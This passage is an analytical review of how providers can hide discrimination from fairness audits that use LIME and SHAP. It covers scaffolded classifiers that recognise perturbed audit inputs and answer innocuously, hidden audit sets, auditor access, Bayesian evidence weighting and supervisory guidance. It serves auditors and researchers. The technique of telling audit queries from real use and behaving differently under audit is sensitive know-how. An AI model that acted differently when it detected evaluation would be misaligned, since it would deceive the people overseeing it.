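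Godinot and colleagues report a larger benefit from hiding the audited cases on COMPAS, where the model's approval rates differed by 0.164 between racial groups and the provider wanted to hide half of that gap. The audit covered 1,389 defendants from a pool of 2,778, and each check item had an 80% chance of going unrecognised. When the provider knew which cases were audited, it changed 39 answers, and the chance of detecting this with 20 check items was 36.5%. When the cases were hidden, it changed 156 answers, and the chance of detection rose to 60.1%. With 50 check items, hiding the cases raised the chance of detection from 68% to 90%.

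These figures probably overstate the gain. The theorem behind them gives a number of changes sufficient for the provider to pass with a chosen probability, here 80%, but Godinot and colleagues treat it as the number the provider needs. In this case the theorem's safety margin was larger than the limit, so they assumed the provider would erase the pool's whole gap. The counts for all seven of their experimental settings match that assumption. Much of the improvement therefore comes from comparing a provider who hides half the gap with one who removes all of it. By the table's normal approximation, about 94 changes would be enough to pass 80% of the time, and 20 check items would catch them about 42% of the time.

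The check items are very effective against cruder deception, even without a hidden audit set. If a provider answered the whole pool with an innocuous rule that gave different answers from its usual rule for 10% of people, an auditor with 20 unrecognised check items would detect the switch 88% of the time.

Providers are still hard to catch when one group is small. On a dataset of hateful posts in which the smaller language group made up 8% of the pool, an audit with even 50 check items caught the provider only 2.8% of the time. Godinot and colleagues recommend sampling more evenly from the groups. The pool also has to resemble the cases the model handles in ordinary use, because a provider can make decisions fair for the pool and leave everyone else's unchanged.

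The protocol doesn't protect LIME or SHAP from a scaffolded classifier, because the classifier's detector doesn't need to know which answers the auditor will read. The check items wouldn't expose the classifier either, since it always gives the same answer to a given record. But a pool of real records would reveal its gap in outcomes.

All these methods assume that the auditor is honest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers a company that colludes with the auditor. Cryptographic proofs don't solve this problem, because they show that a calculation is correct, not that the auditor entered the model's real answers.

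### Access to weights, code and logs

Companies resist giving auditors deeper access because it could expose trade secrets and personal data. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho measured how much deeper access helps. They trained thousands of small neural networks as audit targets, then trained other networks, called probes, to audit them with different amounts of access, data and computing power.

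Access to the model's internal activations did little to improve estimates of the gap in outcomes between two groups. It reduced the average error by 0.01 to 0.03, while increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes. The gap is the difference between the model's average outputs for the two groups, so an auditor who sees enough outputs can estimate it without seeing the activations.

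Access mattered much more for catching false answers. A dishonest developer reported the model's response to a similar input that had received the opposite decision. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes on how well they separated false responses from honest ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes that saw only the decisions scored about 0.5, however much data and computing power they had. On average, adding the model's raw score raised this by 0.08, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, and the first hidden layer by 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing.

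Even with every layer, the average was only about 0.69, although the best combinations did better. The networks had five input features, so the results may not carry over to a bank's model. The probes also had no check items. An auditor who knows some of the model's usual answers can catch false ones from the decisions alone, so deeper access isn't the only remedy.

This experiment doesn't show how well internal access would expose a scaffolded classifier. The false responses came with activations from another input, and the probes could learn to detect that mismatch. A scaffolded classifier computes its answer from the input it receives, so it doesn't produce this mismatch.

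The case for giving auditors access to weights, code or logs rests on reasoning, because Goyal and colleagues did not test it. An auditor who read the code would find a scaffolded classifier built from separate components, like Slack and colleagues'. If the provider trained a single neural network to imitate the whole classifier, the code might look ordinary, and the switch between biased and unbiased behavior would be somewhere in the weights.

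An auditor with the model's weights could run it privately, as often as needed. The provider would not see the queries, so it could not tailor answers to them, but a detector built into the model would still detect LIME's perturbed copies of an input.

Logs of past decisions would let the auditor compare outcomes for real people without sending any queries. The model made those decisions before the audit, so they reflect its normal behavior. But the provider could edit the logs, or hand over the weights of a model it doesn't use. An auditor can check for both by collecting decision letters from applicants and comparing them with the logs and with the outputs of the supplied model.

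## What an innocuous explanation is evidence of

An auditor without access to weights, code or logs may have little besides LIME or SHAP explanations. Suppose race ranks low in nearly all of them, and the lender says this proves its model doesn't use race. The auditor first has to decide what claim the explanations are meant to support.

In most audits, the claim is that a real applicant's race makes no difference to the model's lending decision. This differs from claiming that both groups have equal outcomes. It also doesn't cover what the model would do with a record that no applicant could have.

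### Two senses of reliance

A model relies on race on real inputs if two records that could both belong to real applicants differ only in race and get different outputs. It relies on race on all possible inputs if this happens with any such pair of records, including records that nobody could have. Writing r for race and u for all the other features, both definitions look for a pair with

m(r, u) ≠ m(r′, u)

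but for reliance on real inputs, (r, u) and (r′, u) must both be reasonably likely to occur in use.

Real inputs are also possible inputs, so a scaffolded classifier that discriminates against real applicants relies on race in both senses. A coefficient of zero for race can be true only as a statement about an average. LIME fits its formula to 5,000 inputs, only one of which is a real record, and the classifier does ignore race on nearly all the others.

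There are two ways to describe what went wrong for the COMPAS defendant whose race coefficient fell from −0.42 to 0.0. One is that the explainer was wrong. The auditor wanted to know why the model had classified this defendant as high-risk, and LIME attributed the classification to a made-up column that had not affected it. Rawal and colleagues defend a principle that supports this view. Under on-manifold evaluation, as they call it, the explanation of a real case should not depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs. The scaffolding changed only that behaviour, so the explanation should have stayed the same.

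The other description is that LIME correctly fitted a formula to the model's outputs on a set of perturbed inputs, and the model is innocuous on almost all of those inputs. The auditor made the mistake of reading a statement about the perturbed inputs as a statement about defendants.

People who hold these views can agree on every measurement and still disagree about what an explanation means. How the explanation is used usually settles the question. Regulation B requires a refusal notice to give the factors the lender "actually considered", so a notice that leaves out race is false if race decided the case, however well LIME's formula fits. An engineer who wants to know how a model would behave in a country with a different population has more reason to care about inputs that are unusual today.

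### When another feature predicts race perfectly

Judging explanations only by the model's behaviour on real people causes problems when another feature predicts race exactly, although it seems natural for an audit to do this and to say that the explainer was wrong. Suppose that district now matches race for every real applicant, both for the lender that decides by race alone and for the lender that decides by district alone. No two real applicants differ only in race or only in district, so by the definition above neither lender relies on either feature on real inputs. Yet both lenders approve everybody of one race and nobody of the other.

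Under a looser definition, a model would rely on any feature that predicts its outputs among real people, so both lenders would rely fully on both features. Under either definition, the two lenders behave the same way on real people, so an explanation that depends only on that behaviour has to be the same for both. Rawal and colleagues also want explanations to differ when two models make similar predictions by different internal mechanisms, a requirement they call model relativism. Here that requirement conflicts with on-manifold evaluation.

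Unrealistic inputs do distinguish the lenders if both are honest about their rules, because the two return opposite answers whenever race and district differ. But the race-based lender can add scaffolding, with a detector that judges an input to be real when race and district agree, and district as the innocuous rule:

| Race, district | Occurs among real applicants | Race-based lender | District-based lender | Race-based lender with scaffolding |
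|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | no | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | no | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns are identical, so the scaffolded lender and the district-based lender compute the same function, though their code differs and perhaps their motives do too. No black-box audit could tell them apart, even by trying every possible input. When SHAP gives district all the influence and race none, it describes that function exactly. The lender has concealed its reason for the rule, which an auditor would have to look for in the code or in the lender's emails.

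If district matches race for only 95% of applicants, the explainer can again be wrong about real people. If the detector has enough other columns to recognise the other 5% as real, the scaffolded lender judges them by race. SHAP may still credit district, but the lender's decisions about these applicants would show otherwise. So whether a model "really" uses race or district affects its decisions about real applicants only to the extent that such people exist. With dozens of columns, some combination of ordinary features may predict race so well that there are very few of them.

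### The sceptical argument

Perfect predictors are rare, and in most audits there is a fact about whether race affects real decisions. A sceptic can argue that an innocuous explanation doesn't establish it:

1. LIME and SHAP use inputs that a model can distinguish from the ones it receives in real use.
2. A model can behave differently on those inputs.
3. An auditor who has only the explanation cannot rule out that this model does so.
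4. Therefore an innocuous explanation does not show that the model treats real people innocuously.

Better sampling is the obvious answer to the claim about distinguishable inputs, because the argument fails if perturbed inputs look exactly like real records. The argument also doesn't apply to methods that run the audited model only on real records, as one way of estimating conditional Shapley values does. These are good reasons not to dismiss all explanations, but an auditor can't easily tell whether a particular sampler is realistic enough. She can train her own detector to separate real from perturbed inputs. If it is right 99% of the time, a provider could do the same. If it is right only 55% of the time, a provider with more data or a better model might still do much better, so a low score doesn't prove that the inputs are indistinguishable.

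Researchers have built models that behave differently on perturbed inputs. The best objection to distrusting other models' explanations on this basis is that ordinary training isn't designed to produce this behavior. A developer has to build it in deliberately, and most don't want to. On this view, the experiments prove that fraud is possible but don't make the explanations of ordinary models less trustworthy.

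In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) trained a linear regression and a random forest on the same diabetes data. The models performed about equally well and agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ considerably even for a patient who got the same prediction from both. Nobody had designed either model to mislead, but ordinary training had left their outputs free to differ on inputs unlike the training data. In another example, SHAP's explanations of a breast cancer classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same kind of classifier trained on random labels.

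Accidental differences like these can exaggerate the role of race as easily as hide it, so they don't consistently favour the provider, and an auditor can allow for them as ordinary errors. But they also give a dishonest provider an easier method than scaffolding. Suppose a biased model has a 5% chance of getting an innocuous explanation by accident. If a provider trains 20 variants with different settings, and their chances are independent, there is a 64% probability (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will look innocent. The provider can deploy that one, and there will be no detector to find. The objection about ordinary training is therefore a reason to trust explanations of honest developers' models, but not of models selected this way.

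The auditor can look for a switch by comparing the model's answers on perturbed inputs with its answers on similar real records, reading the code if she is allowed to, or testing whether changing race alone changes decisions about real applicants. These checks go beyond the explanation, but they don't replace it as evidence of the model's innocence. By itself, passing a check for switching is only weak evidence that a model is fair, because an openly racist model would pass too. The check is useful mainly because it makes the innocuous explanation more credible, much as a calibration certificate does for a thermometer's reading.

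The argument's conclusion follows if "show" means "prove", but a similar argument would apply to almost any finite test of a model. If "show" means "provide evidence for", the conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises establish only that deception is possible. The strength of the evidence depends on how common deception is.

### How much an innocuous result is worth

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence. Here it is the probability of an innocuous result if the model is unbiased, divided by the probability of the same result if the model is biased. After the audit, an auditor updates the odds that the model is unbiased by multiplying them by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the result is no evidence either way.

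As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an unbiased model gives an innocuous result 95% of the time, an openly biased model does so 5% of the time, and a scaffolded model always does. "Result" here means the outcome of the whole audit, under whatever standard the auditor set beforehand. If a share s of biased models are scaffolded, then

likelihood ratio of an innocuous result = 0.95 / [0.05 · (1 − s) + s]

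A result that shows bias has its own ratio, this time in favour of the model being biased. An openly biased model produces such a result 95% of the time, a scaffolded one never does, and an unbiased one does 5% of the time:

likelihood ratio of a result that shows bias = 0.95 · (1 − s) / 0.05 = 19 · (1 − s)

The table also gives the share of models that are actually biased after each result, if 200 of every 1,000 audited models are biased.

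| Biased models that are scaffolded | Ratio, innocuous result | Biased among models that look innocuous | Ratio, result shows bias | Biased among models that look biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 19 | 1.3% | 19 | 83% |
| a tenth | 6.6 | 3.7% | 17 | 81% |
| half | 1.8 | 12% | 9.5 | 70% |

If no biased models are scaffolded, an innocuous result lowers the probability that a model is biased from 20% to 1.3%. If half of them are scaffolded, the probability falls only to 12%, and most of the biased models pass. Scaffolding just a tenth of them nearly triples the share of biased models among those that pass, compared with no scaffolding.

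A result that shows bias loses much less of its value than an innocuous one, because providers have a motive to make biased models look fair but hardly any motive to make fair models look biased. The false alarm rate therefore stays at 5%, and scaffolding weakens the result only by making it rarer among biased models. If 95% of biased models were scaffolded perfectly, the ratio would fall to 0.95 and an alarm would no longer be evidence of bias. In practice, scaffolding often fails to hide all the bias, particularly from SHAP, so some scaffolded models would still trigger alarms and the ratio would stay higher.

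An explanation that shows reliance on race still needs checking, because a model may respond erratically to race on records that nobody could have and ignore it on realistic ones. The auditor can check for this with real records.

Making the explainer more accurate on models without scaffolding would make an innocuous result only slightly stronger evidence. Even if every unbiased model looked innocuous and every openly biased one looked biased, the ratio would be 1/s, or 10 when a tenth of biased models are scaffolded. Repeating the test would also add little. Without scaffolding, a second independent innocuous result would raise the ratio from 19 to 361. With a tenth of biased models scaffolded, it would raise the ratio only from 6.6 to 8.8, because scaffolded models are designed to pass every time. A third innocuous result would lower the ratio slightly, since unbiased models sometimes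 fail by chance and scaffolded ones never do.

Measures aimed at the scaffolding help more. Suppose half of biased models are scaffolded, and better sampling exposes half of those. The ratio for an innocuous result then rises from 1.8 to 3.5. Alternatively, the auditor could add a check for switching that catches 80% of scaffolded models and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Passing this check alone has a ratio of only about 1.7, because most openly biased models pass it too. Passing both tests has a ratio of 7.3 if the tests' errors are independent. This is more than double the product of the two separate ratios, because the explanation catches most of the openly biased models and the check for switching catches most of the scaffolded ones.

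Nobody knows the true value of s, and the experiments on scaffolding were not designed to estimate it. But the probability that a biased model looks innocuous rises in proportion to s, so an auditor can use an average of the values she considers possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that no biased models are scaffolded and a 20% chance that half are, the average is a tenth and the ratio is 6.6. Her conclusion is therefore nearly the same as if she had good evidence that a tenth of biased models are scaffolded.

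### Cooperative and adversarial audits

The value of an innocuous explanation as evidence depends mainly on who is asking for it. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative contexts, where everyone involved wants the same thing, from adversarial ones, where their interests conflict. Developers debugging their own model are in a cooperative context, and a company working with doctors on a tool for diagnosing skin cancer mostly is too. A bank that has to explain a refusal to an applicant who may sue is in an adversarial context.

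In a cooperative audit, s is close to zero and the ratio for an innocuous result can stay near 19. A bank that runs SHAP privately to check whether its model has picked up a bias has no reason to deceive itself. The same SHAP values from the same model are weaker evidence when the bank submits them to a regulator, who has to consider how the bank chose the model and what it would have done if the explanations had looked bad.

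Bordt and colleagues argue that an explanation builds trust only when the recipient can test it and the provider will have to deal with the recipient again. A provider that expects many more audits has much more to lose from a false explanation than one that needs a single approval. This suggests that s should be lower where supervision is continuous and penalties for deception are heavy. It should be higher where the regulator announces its method in advance, because the provider then knows which perturbations to train a detector on.

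A company's interests can conflict with its vendor's as well as with its regulator's. A bank that buys a credit model may want to know whether it discriminates, while the vendor wants the sale. The bank's SHAP analysis is then adversarial with respect to the vendor, even if nobody at the bank thinks of it that way. A similar conflict can arise inside a company when a team's bonus depends on getting its model approved.

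The provider has the most freedom when it also produces the explanation. Bordt and colleagues list four things it can choose: the explanation method, the method's settings, the exact shape of the model, and the reference data if the method uses any. They found that four methods gave markedly different attributions for the same person and model. Counterfactual explanations, which name a change that would have reversed the decision, leave even more choice. With a common type of model on German Credit, each applicant had more than 100. An auditor who runs LIME or SHAP herself, on her own reference data, leaves the provider only the choice of the model's shape, which is what scaffolding exploits.

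### How far the published conclusions go

Slack and colleagues conclude that existing methods are "not sufficient for ascertaining discriminatory behavior" in sensitive applications. Their experiments support this if it means that an innocuous explanation alone can't settle whether a classifier discriminates. They also cite Zachary Lipton's stronger view that after-the-fact explanations can never definitively prove or disprove that a classifier is unfair. Neither statement implies that such explanations are worthless. An experiment in which every model is scaffolded can't show that they are, because it effectively sets s to 1.

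Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja write that "even a few non-deceived instances would be enough to raise the alarm", so they consider their improved explainers useful even against a cautious provider who hides the bias most of the time. Whether a few instances are enough depends on how often explanations of an unbiased model rank race first by mistake. If 5% did, an audit of 617 defendants would produce about 31 false alarms. If almost none did, two or three cases would be strong evidence of bias.

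For ordinary SHAP, the second situation is more realistic when the model isn't supposed to respond to race. If every coalition is evaluated, a feature that never changes the output gets an attribution of exactly zero, so even a small attribution to race means that something in the model responds to it, though that might be a fraud filter rather than the lending rule. Realistic sampling can weaken this guarantee. Conditional Shapley values can credit race even if the model ignores it. So can gLIME, because a linear formula that fits a curved relation badly may use a correlated feature to reduce its error. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja count only cases in which race ranks first, which makes false positives less likely, but an auditor who adopts their explainers should first find out how often race ranks first for models known to ignore it.

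Bordt and colleagues take the most sceptical position on adversarial audits. They argue that an examiner who can query the model well enough to check its explanations should "simply ignore the explanations" and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates on records she chooses. This is good advice for finding a gap in approval rates, but less convincing for finding its cause. An examiner who runs LIME or SHAP herself is also querying the model directly. Bordt and colleagues allow that her tests may resemble explanation methods, provided that she designs and runs them. They may therefore disagree less than their wording suggests with someone who finds a carefully checked explanation useful.

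They also argue that, even without manipulation, a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision, so an examiner with the full source code couldn't say which of two sensible explanations was correct. This seems right for the lenders whose districts match race perfectly. It is less persuasive for a model that decides by race alone when other features predict race poorly. Explanation methods may divide credit differently among ten features that all matter, but an explanation that gives race no credit in this case is false about the people concerned.

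Popoola and Sheppard formalise this scepticism. They prove that for any after-the-fact method that sees only a model's inputs and outputs, a fair model and an unfair one can receive the same distribution of explanations. They conclude that such methods are "structurally incapable" of certifying that a model's reasoning is fair, however much researchers improve them. The unfair model in their proof is in effect a scaffolded classifier with a perfect detector, since it behaves unfairly on real data and matches a fair model on the auditor's queries.

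The proof covers less than the proposition claims, because it needs the auditor's queries to avoid any real input on which the fair and unfair models disagree. This construction is impossible if a method queries the model only on real records. Such a method could still give two models the same explanations, as it does for the race-based and district-based lenders when the match is perfect, but those lenders also make the same decision as each other on every real applicant. The proof also conflicts with Popoola and Sheppard's definition of fairness, which requires that people who are alike in all relevant respects receive the same distribution of explanations whatever their group. Under this definition, two models that get the same explanation for every person, as in the proof, can't differ in fairness. The argument works if "unfair" instead means that the model discriminates in use.

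They also describe a passed audit as giving "a lower bound on procedural fairness, never a certificate". They are right that it is not a certificate, but "lower bound" seems to be the wrong way round. As they say themselves, a model that passes may be as unfair as its provider likes, so passing sets no minimum on its fairness. Bias that the auditor confirms does set a minimum on a model's unfairness, since she may have missed more. Their practical advice fits this better than their wording does. The audit they recommend begins by comparing outcomes between groups, and they warn that the SHAP-based test they suggest for black-box audits cannot detect this kind of deception.

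### What supervisors ask of firms

Financial supervisors increasingly expect firms to explain their models, and some name LIME and SHAP as ways to do so. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), published by the Bank for International Settlements, summarises guidance that the International Association of Insurance Supervisors issued the same year. Under this guidance, supervisors should require insurers to explain the results of their AI systems meaningfully, especially where the results materially affect consumers or the insurer's solvency. Permission to use a complex system could depend on the insurer also using tools such as Shapley values or LIME, "with recognition of the limitations of such techniques".

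Under the guidance, these tools aren't always enough. If the risks are high or the tools have limitations, insurers could consider a simpler model. If a very complex system can't be explained as well as desired, they should consider other safeguards, such as human oversight, and document them. Auditors and supervisors should get more technical detail than policyholders.

The guidance includes an example sentence for customers that attributes 40% of the influence on a premium to driving history, 30% to vehicle type and 20% to location. If these figures come from SHAP, they fairly summarise a model that wasn't built to fool it, although they don't show whether each factor raised or lowered the premium. With a scaffolded model, SHAP figures could support an equally tidy sentence about factors that had no effect on the price. The insurer runs the tool on its own model and reports the result,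 so a supervisor who relies on that report is in the adversarial position that Bordt and colleagues describe, in which the provider, here the insurer, still controls all four choices.

The limitations of explanation tools that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list include explanations that don't reflect the model's actual decision and misleading ones that look plausible. They also cite Bordt and colleagues on adversarial contexts. The guidance, as they summarise it, doesn't include a check that the model behaves the same way on perturbed and real inputs, but a supervisor could add one without changing the rest.

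In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, feature importance and SHAP were the most widely used explanation methods among financial firms. About half the respondents said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because other companies had supplied the models. A firm in that position can unknowingly pass on a vendor's deception. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates forbids firms from treating a supplier's model as fit for purpose unless they fully understand it.

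The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA, 2025) announced an opinion that includes explainability in its expectations of insurers, along with fairness, record-keeping and human oversight. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) is more doubtful about explanations as evidence. Its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025), written partly for the experts working out how to apply the EU's AI Act, accepts that explanation methods help researchers and developers, but calls their secure and reliable use in official assessments and consumer protection "questionable".

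The insurance guidance suggests simpler models as an alternative. A supervisor could read a short formula directly, without needing perturbed inputs. Bordt and colleagues expect such models to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this in an adversarial setting.
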